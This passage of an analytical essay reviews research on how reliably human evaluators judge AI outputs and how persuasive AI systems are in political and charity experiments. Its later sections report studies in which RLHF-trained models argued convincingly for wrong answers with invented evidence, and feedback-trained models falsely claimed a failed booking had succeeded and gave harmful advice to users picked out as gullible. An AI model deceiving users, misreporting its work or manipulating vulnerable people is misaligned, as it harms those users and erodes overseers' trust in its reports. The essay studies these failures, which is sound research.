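Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, tested whether survey answers are unstable because the questions are vague or because the opinions themselves are unstable. If vague questions were the cause, the instability should affect nearly everyone. They compared people who knew which party or candidate stood further left on an issue with people who did not, using sets of four questions to reduce error. Among people who knew this for all four questions, views in two interviews had an average correlation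 of 0.82, compared with 0.34 among those who knew it for none. Freeder, Lenz and Turney conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

People who already care about an issue may learn where the parties stand on it, so Freeder and colleagues do not claim that knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable. Either way, the people with steady answers had something to base them on. Evaluators comparing two explanations of a tax rule, or two drafts of an email, have no party position to rely on, so they are probably closer to the group whose correlation was 0.34.

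### Defending answers they never gave

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people have settled views by secretly changing their answers. In the original experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect researchers call *choice blindness*.

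In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people had given in a survey. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of those statements beside the participants' original marks. For example, "ought to be forbidden" became "ought to be permitted". The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers.

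Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. The average undetected reversal moved their answer 4.4 places on the scale, so they had not been indifferent. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than the others.

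Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found similar results for political opinions during a Swedish general election. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of altered answers, and the false answers changed how some of them intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such change in Argentina. Their participants were less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they didn't notice the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion seems to have survived.

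These experiments probably make people look more changeable than they are, because someone who sees what looks like their own mark on a paper form will reasonably assume they put it there. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), participants corrected 12 percent of the alterations in an experiment that used a magic trick on paper, and 41 percent in another that used a computer, which people know can malfunction. The designs differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people treat the form as evidence of what they think, which they would have little need to do if they had firm opinions.

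### What each reading predicts for evaluators

The three accounts of survey answers lead to different predictions about people who compare AI outputs:

| Test | Evaluators guess | Evaluators have settled views but report them noisily | Evaluators form a view on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people rate the same pair | They agree about half the time | They agree if their tastes match and their errors are small | They agree if the same features catch their attention |
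| One person rates a pair again later | The ratings match about half the time | The ratings match apart from random slips | The ratings often differ when the answers are close |
| The developer changes the order or the instructions | No consistent effect | Little effect | Ratings shift in a predictable direction |
| An answer becomes more confident, with the same facts | No effect | Only people who value confidence prefer it | Even people who don't value confidence may prefer it |

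The last two rows matter most for training, because consistent shifts in ratings, unlike random slips, do not cancel out.

### How often evaluators agree

Agreement between evaluators is well above chance in some projects and barely above it in others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that the people OpenAI had selected and trained to compare answers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 percent of the time on a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online compared answers from the same set and matched the existing choices only 56.1 percent of the time.

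That last figure is almost exactly how often the person with six considerations for and four against would give the same answer twice. We can't conclude much from this, because low agreement between people has at least two possible causes. Suppose 67 of 100 evaluators always prefer answer A and the other 33 always prefer answer B. Two evaluators picked at random would agree about 56 percent of the time, even though each has a settled view. If all 100 instead formed a view on the spot and chose A two times in three, two of them would also agree about 56 percent of the time.

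The developer could tell these cases apart by showing evaluators the same pair again after a few weeks. In the first case, everyone would repeat their choice, and in the second only 56 percent would. Researchers seldom do this. *Consistency is Key* (Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on human labelling of text and found that studies rarely report how often people agree with their own earlier labels.

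There is some evidence for both causes. Wu cites one study in which evaluators' preferences differed systematically on more than 30 percent of examples, which suggests real differences in taste. In another study he cites, small changes to the wording or display of the task shifted people's preferences, as we would expect if they formed them on the spot.

Developers can deal with order effects fairly easily. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. Developers can turn a preference for one side into random noise by showing each answer on the left in half of the comparisons. They can't do the same with a confident tone, because it stays with the answer wherever it appears on the screen.

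### Evaluators who didn't notice a swap

Wu's main experiment tested for choice blindness in people comparing AI answers. Participants picked the better of two answers, then saw their choice again on the next page and explained why it was better. In four of each person's comparisons, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

Participants detected 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people once associated Lucifer with the planet Venus, which appears as a bright star in the morning. The next page showed the rival answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

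Wu treats undetected swaps as a threat to the data that developers train on. But in ordinary work nobody swaps the answers, and the platform can record a choice before asking anyone to explain it. People missed 91 percent of the swaps, but that figure doesn't measure how many choices are wrong. The participants may have chosen well and then forgotten, since the second page showed only one answer and gave them no reason to suspect a trick. Some of their explanations fit the answer they had originally picked. The study is also small and has a single author.

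The experiment shows that these evaluators' verdicts were not firm enough for them to notice a reversal moments later. Verdicts this weak are very different from a voter's loyalty to a party. Asking evaluators to explain their choices in writing is also a poor safeguard, because their explanations of swapped choices were as long as their explanations of real ones and took as long to write.

Replacing people with AI judges does not obviously help. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 1.5 percent of these false statements when its earlier reasoning was on record and 51.7 percent when the record contained only its choice. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but explicitly pressed it to change, the typical model did so about 91 percent of the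 time. All fifteen are older models, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

### Confident tone and length

The two readings differ most clearly over features that evaluators would not accept as reasons, such as an assertive style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had AI systems write answers in more and less assertive styles, then asked crowdworkers to rate the answers and mark specific kinds of error, including factual ones. They compared the results with more careful expert annotations and found that the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The crowdworkers' overall ratings also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

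People looking for factual errors find fewer in assertive answers. The sampling model can explain this, because an assertive sentence brings fewer doubts to mind, and an evaluator who doesn't doubt a claim has no reason to examine it. A settled taste for confident writing could explain why people rate such answers higher, but it can't easily explain why they find fewer errors. The drop in errors found is the best evidence that the text being judged influences how evaluators judge it, though the experiment did not measure what they were thinking.

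The evidence on answer length is more ambiguous. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward during training across three sets of training comparisons. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains from ordinary reward models. But evaluators may have a settled and reasonable preference for detail, so a preference for length does not show that they form their views on the spot.

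Some of the bias towards length may not come from evaluators. Singhal and colleagues traced most of it to reward models, which readily learn a tendency towards length from the comparisons. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after reversing a random half of the choices, which removed any information about what people preferred. The scores still tended to rise with length, and the link appeared stronger than in a model trained on the original choices. So a developer who sees an AI's answers growing longer can't assume that evaluators preferred longer answers.

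Wu also tested which choices matter most to a reward model. He reversed 30 percent of the choices, in one test where one answer was clearly ahead and in another where the two were close. Reversing the clear choices left most of the reward model's signal intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. Under the sampling model, tone and presentation should also have the most influence on close choices. But Wu reversed every close choice in the group, and a bias towards confident answers would reverse only some of them, so the real damage should be smaller.

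### Guidelines, training and checkable answers

The comparison with surveys is limited because a survey respondent must rely on memory, while an evaluator can reread both AI outputs on the screen. This removes much of the forgetting that makes survey answers unstable. It also means that most of the considerations an evaluator uses come from the outputs. In the example with ten considerations, the question supplied one of the three that decided the answer. An evaluator who knows little about the subject may get all three from the AI.

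Evaluators also have instructions, which most survey respondents lack. A guideline such as "check the facts before you consider the style" brings a consideration to mind, as the question about American reporters did, but this one is useful. If all evaluators follow it, their ratings should become more alike and less dependent on tone. The trained OpenAI evaluators agreed more often than the crowdworkers and researchers who judged Anthropic's comparisons, although the tasks differed.

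However, evaluators can agree and still be wrong, for example when a confident tone leads them to miss the same error. A developer who trains evaluators until they agree could make their bias more consistent, unless the training also teaches them to find errors.

Asking evaluators to think harder may not be enough to make their ratings reliable either. Zaller and Feldman expected people to give more reliable answers if they first discussed what the question meant to them, because more considerations would come to mind. The answers were no more stable a month later, and those of less politically aware people seemed to become less stable. A design flaw may explain this, because only the comparison group was explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the question, which made people with weak opinions more likely to drop out of that group. But Zaller and Feldman also cite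 experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which explaining their reasons made people's stated attitudes less predictive of their behaviour, especially when they knew little about the subject. Developers who ask evaluators to justify each choice should test whether this improves the choices.

Being able to check an answer changes the task more than any of this. An evaluator who runs a program and sees it crash doesn't need to have a settled view of it already or to weigh whatever considerations come to mind, because the crash outweighs them all. An evaluator judging a legal argument without such a check can follow the instruction to put accuracy first and still have little to go on except how accurate the argument sounds.

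## Is AI more persuasive than human campaigners?

According to the ceiling argument, a better persuader would do little better with the same audience. Research on campaigns can't test this because it covers only human persuaders. Researchers can test it by giving an AI and a skilled person the same task and the same kind of audience, then checking whether their effects are about the same size.

### A tie with advertisements, then a lead

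In the first comparisons, AI was about as persuasive as campaign material. In the experiment on college fees, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 points, and about 5 points of each effect remained five weeks later. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it introduced itself as a person. Chen and colleagues compared it with a strong video. They chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research, and at three minutes it was much longer than most campaign advertisements.

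A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered college fees, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage, where both the advertisement and the chatbot argued against an increase. The chatbot still had no advantage. It won over almost the same share of people as the advertisements, which did slightly better on a five-point agreement scale.

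Later models outperformed a human advocate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In August 2025, four of the models raised support for lower college fees by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate.

The minimum wage comparison is weaker, because a fault in the survey showed people a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead used the advertisement's effect from their 2025 experiment, 9.7 points, and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment reduced the estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. They describe these differences as small, so it is odd that the adjustment removed two fifths of the effect. The chatbots' lead was probably between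 4 and 8 points.

A second experiment, in November 2025, included no advertisements. Four models argued against the view each participant had stated, and the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the chatbots' lead over advertisements to the newer models, but the conversations had also changed. The chatbot in the second 2025 experiment wrote a median of 281 words and followed advice adapted from training materials for canvassers. The August 2025 chatbots wrote 614 words and had instructions either simply to persuade or to use information. Better instructions and longer answers might explain part of the gain. A seven-turn conversation also takes much longer than a short advertisement, and a campaign with several minutes of a voter's attention could show more than one advertisement.

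### Why advertisements do so well in these experiments

The advocate's 13.5-point effect is about a hundred times the average effect of campaign contact near a general election. One reason is that survey participants have to watch. Chen and colleagues asked experts in this kind of experiment how much of an advertisement's effect would remain if it ran before a YouTube video and viewers couldn't skip it. The 12 who replied gave a median answer of 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent.

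But forced viewing can't be the main reason. Participants in Coppock and colleagues' experiments also had to watch and answered straight afterwards, yet presidential advertisements moved their voting intentions by only 0.7 points. The larger difference is that most people have thought much less about college fees for undocumented immigrants than about whom they want as president. The scoring also contributes, because the experiments on college fees counted everyone who ended up on the supporting side. Someone who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, counted as much as a complete convert.

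These reasons are enough to explain why the two sets of results differ. An effect of 13 points shrinks to about 5 after five weeks. If the effect in the field is 14 percent of that, it is 0.7 points, measured in support for one policy rather than in votes.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading people outside a survey. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward, and compared this with recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

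| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, no reward | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation assumes that advertisements keep 1 percent of their survey effect, the lowest figure any expert gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. Advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded if they kept 14 percent, the experts' median estimate. If both methods kept the same share, advertisements would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper than chatbots.

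Chatbots probably keep a larger share, because anyone who replies to one is paying some attention. But Chen and colleagues found that the people they recruited through Meta engaged less than the survey participants had. Even if newer models are 50% more persuasive, a chatbot would still cost between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is only someone who changed their view of a policy, and nobody checked how they voted.

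Reach is a bigger problem for chatbots than price. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (less than 1 percent) sent the chatbot two or more messages. A YouTube viewer, by contrast, sees an advertisement without having to do anything.

### Talking about candidates

The ceiling argument is weakest on policy questions, so its defenders can fairly ask how AI affects the choice of candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments. Three covered national elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025, and the fourth covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five exchanges with an AI shifted opinion in all four.

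*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American election, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a preference scale. That is several times the effect of the 2016 advertisements. The comparison is loose, though, because a 3.9-point shift on that scale doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of people changed their vote. Chen and colleagues also object that the advertising figures come from earlier studies with different participants and settings.

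The result suggests that conversation can move settled partisans further than an advertisement can, but that their existing views still matter a great deal. In other experiments, chatbots produced effects of 12 to 20 points on policies, three to five times as large. The scales differ, but research on human persuaders also finds smaller effects for well-known candidates than for unfamiliar policies.

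### An AI trained on changed minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain, covering 19 models, 707 political positions and 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once. The experiments included tests of AI trained on how much it changes people's opinions.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after, to predict opinion change from the conversation so far. At each turn, a chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the reward model selected the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is best-of-n sampling, with replies chosen for predicted opinion change instead of predicted approval from evaluators.

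For open models with only basic training in conversation, using a reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It made one small model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, it added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write replies that vary less, which would leave the reward model less to choose between.

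Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference to how persuasive the models were. Those conversations may have succeeded mainly because the participants were easy to persuade.

Larger models were also more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. By this estimate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones tested would gain about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, so later training can matter as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power. Giving the AI personal information about the participant, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

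### More claims and more false ones

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on canvassers' listening methods did worse than both. This may help explain the ties in 2025, since Chen and colleagues had used such methods.

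Chatbots were generally more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that companies had trained.

Models were less accurate when they produced more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Using the reward model to choose replies for persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods.

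False claims don't seem to be why these conversations persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The models more likely made false claims because they were asked for more facts than they reliably knew. A persuader therefore has little to gain from lying, but may also have little reason to avoid false claims.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI could be with every advantage combined. A statistical model picked the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal information it predicted would be most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had started out opposed, it was 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint). The AI made an average of about 22 claims in each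 of these 500 conversations, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

These figures describe the best combination of methods available in the spring of 2025, and better methods could exceed them. For example, the reward model could choose only between replies written under the same instructions, and a wider choice might have included more persuasive ones.

The evidence that AI persuades through information is also less consistent than these experiments suggest. Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same information instructions and found no overall benefit. The instructions slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this drop shows that asking for facts can make a model less persuasive. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions did change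 more in conversations that urged the participant to act, for instance by signing a petition, but chatbots may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded.

### World champions with a keyboard

An advertisement can't answer questions, so a more persuasive AI isn't necessarily better than a skilled person in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, then exchanged typed messages with either a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was.

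To find people who could beat the AI, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

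| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | about 12.9 |

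The AI shifted the views of the same kind of audience about 50 percent more than the uncoached debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but became only about a point more persuasive, which could have been due to chance.

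A few individuals might be far more persuasive than their group's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Each estimate is adjusted towards the person's group average, so it would understate the effect of someone exceptionally persuasive. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates looked better than the AI's, but luck alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been equally good. The study therefore found no sign that any human could match the AI under these rules.

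The AI won largely because the rules allowed it to write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers tested an AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote replies of similar length, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also said they had learned less, rated its arguments as weaker, and felt less understood, though this last drop was smaller. Because the researchers assigned the slower version at random, this is better evidence than the earlier correlations that information matters. But the replies were also shorter and came later, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

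The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign might avoid these restrictions and could give its staff a library of ready answers. Canvassers also normally work face to face, where they can build rapport and speak far faster than they could type. The result shows that AI beats experts at live typed argument with strangers, but not that it would beat a good canvasser on the doorstep.

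### Giving money to charity

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the researchers also ran an experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

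The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, because it increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 points more than the canvassers did. Giving up a few pence of a bonus is a small sacrifice, and the canvassers were again typing rather than speaking. Still, the AI's lead was at least as large for this behaviour as it had been for opinions, so its effect can't come only from people telling researchers what they want to hear.

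### People did not notice false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost none of the resistance to made-up claims that Mercier's account of vigilance would predict. They checked each persuader's claims with an automated system and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between that suspicion and the share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

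Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This fits the finding that invented information neither helped nor hurt persuasion. People respond to how much evidence they seem to be getting, and in a typed conversation about public policy they can't easily tell how much of it is real.

However, the participants had little reason to check, since they were paid about £12 an hour and would lose nothing by being wrong. Quiz-takers who earned money for correct answers became warier of an AI that argued for wrong ones, but the AI kept most of its influence.

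### What is left after several months

Four studies contacted people again after they had talked with an AI:

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies, 2025 | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, college fees | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third |
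| Hackenburg and colleagues, the contest with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Of the participants in the contest with experts, 2,782 rated the same policies again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up by publishing a plan beforehand, and nearly a third of the original participants did not take part. A similar check on donations, about four and a half months later, found no detectable difference between people who had talked with the AI and people who had talked with a canvasser.

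Most of the change therefore disappears, but the loss seems to slow over time. If people lost 60 percent of the remaining effect every month, only about 1 percent of the original would be left after five months, but 14 percent was. This suggests that a small part of the shift lasts, although a comparison across different studies is only weak evidence.

A campaign could repeat the conversation. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and people forgot 60 percent of the total before the next one, the effect immediately after each conversation would level off at about 22 points (13 ÷ 0.6, using the formula for repeated broadcasts). But the second conversation might add less than the first, because the person has already heard the best arguments. None of these studies tested whether it does.

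### How close is AI to a limit?

Persuasion can exceed what skilled humans achieve, at least for policy opinions in typed conversation. Debaters with years of practice moved people by 8 or 9 points, and an AI moved similar people by about 13. If the ceiling argument were right, the audience would have limited both to about the same effect.

There are some signs that AI persuasion may have limits of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research on single written messages, in which persuasiveness improved less and less as models grew larger. Part of that limit came from the format, because conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But conversations also show diminishing returns, since each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much computing power.

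Recent models have also not clearly improved on the best results from early 2025. The AI systems in the contest with experts included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much more capable than GPT-4o. The systems' average effect was about 13 points, compared with 15.9 points for the best earlier combination. This suggests that a model can become far better at mathematics and programming without becoming far more persuasive. It doesn't prove that progress has stopped, because the issues were different and the newer systems had no reward model to pick their replies.

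An AI can't keep getting more persuasive for long just by adding information. Tripling its claims, from 12 to 37 per conversation, raised its effect by about 4 points. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take about 110 claims. The AI already writes around 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which take about 8 minutes to read. Three times as many would take 24 minutes, and few people would read them all. Readers' patience therefore limits how much an AI can argue, but a persuader could get around this by finding better arguments.

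Knowledge gives people some protection, which is consistent with the conditions argument. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Suspicion also helps a little. In the experiment on ChatGPT's corrections, a hint of political bias made them 28 percent less effective. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to help less, since the chatbot in the experiment on college fees was just as persuasive when it was identified as an AI.

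The biggest obstacle to AI persuasion is that people won't give a political chatbot their attention. All the large effects in these experiments came from people whom researchers had paid to read and reply. When Chen and colleagues looked for willing voters on Meta's platforms, they found very few. This reluctance protects the public from an AI that has to seek people out, but it does much less to protect the hundreds of millions who already start conversations with chatbots every week to get information.

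## Do human evaluators approve wrong answers that are well argued?

Most voters ignore political chatbots, but evaluators can't ignore an AI in the same way. The fourth premise of the ceiling argument is that it is still as hard to persuade an evaluator to approve something false as it is to persuade a voter to leave their party. Researchers can test this by giving evaluators questions with known answers and counting how often they approve a wrong one.

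### Three minutes for a long passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether human evaluators approve wrong answers that are well argued. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI against a reward model built from people's ratings. They then asked evaluators to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

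In the reading task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, the AI wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had already dropped candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the AI.

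They ran the training three times, twice for the reading task and once for programming. One reading run used a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the other used a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each puzzle. This imitated their evaluators fairly well, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

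The AI hardly got better at either task, but evaluators approved its work more often:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
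| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the AI got wrong, so neither version had the advantage of being right. Each comparison includes about 100 of these questions, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

The evaluators were poor judges of the reading task from the start. The passage alone would take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Before the language model was trained, 41 to 43 percent of their verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. After it was trained with the first reward model, they did worse than guessing.

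The evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort with the trained AI. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the AI, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes after the AI was trained, although the programming figure comes from only ten people.

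Before training, the AI's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up statistics. This fits the finding that people discussing politics with an AI rarely noticed its inaccurate claims.

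The trained AI's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. One evaluator approved a program that passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests for its puzzle. The evaluator rejected the program from the AI's earlier version, which passed 58.3 percent, because it failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained the AI on whether its work was correct. It then became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem, rather than further training itself.

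### What the AI could not learn

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment but found serious faults in its code. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88 percent as missing information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

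The AI usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right, so arguing more convincingly was the main way to get more reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the AI gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the AI and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. They had also switched to a newer AI model and let it reason step by step, but these changes can't explain most of the gain, because accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept the newer model and shortened the story again.

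Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They argued that many companies have to shorten texts in training. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long document either. That situation is reasonable to study, but their original paper did not mention these choices and presented the training as standard practice, so readers could easily think the problem was more common than the experiment shows.

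The critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, but it weakens the evidence about evaluators much less, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. Whatever caused the AI to argue as it did, people who could read the passage and had money at stake approved about 24 points more of its wrong answers. The experiment resembles the best-of-64 example in which evaluators can barely detect quality, except that here the reward model could hardly detect it at all.

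The programming result may be more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the AI's programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But Chandna and colleagues, who did not rerun that experiment, write on LessWrong that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### An AI that singled out gullible users

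The critics agree that training on ratings can reward misleading answers. One of them, Micah Carroll, helped lead an experiment in which it did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small AI models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the type of signal that OpenAI later blamed in part for GPT-4o's flattery. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, so no real people took part.

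In one scenario, the AI tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the AI told them about it. The AI learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make users doubt whether they wanted to go. In another scenario, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users who wanted to steal or take drugs.

The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward bad advice. The AI learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and gave them bad advice, while advising nearly everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this behaviour.

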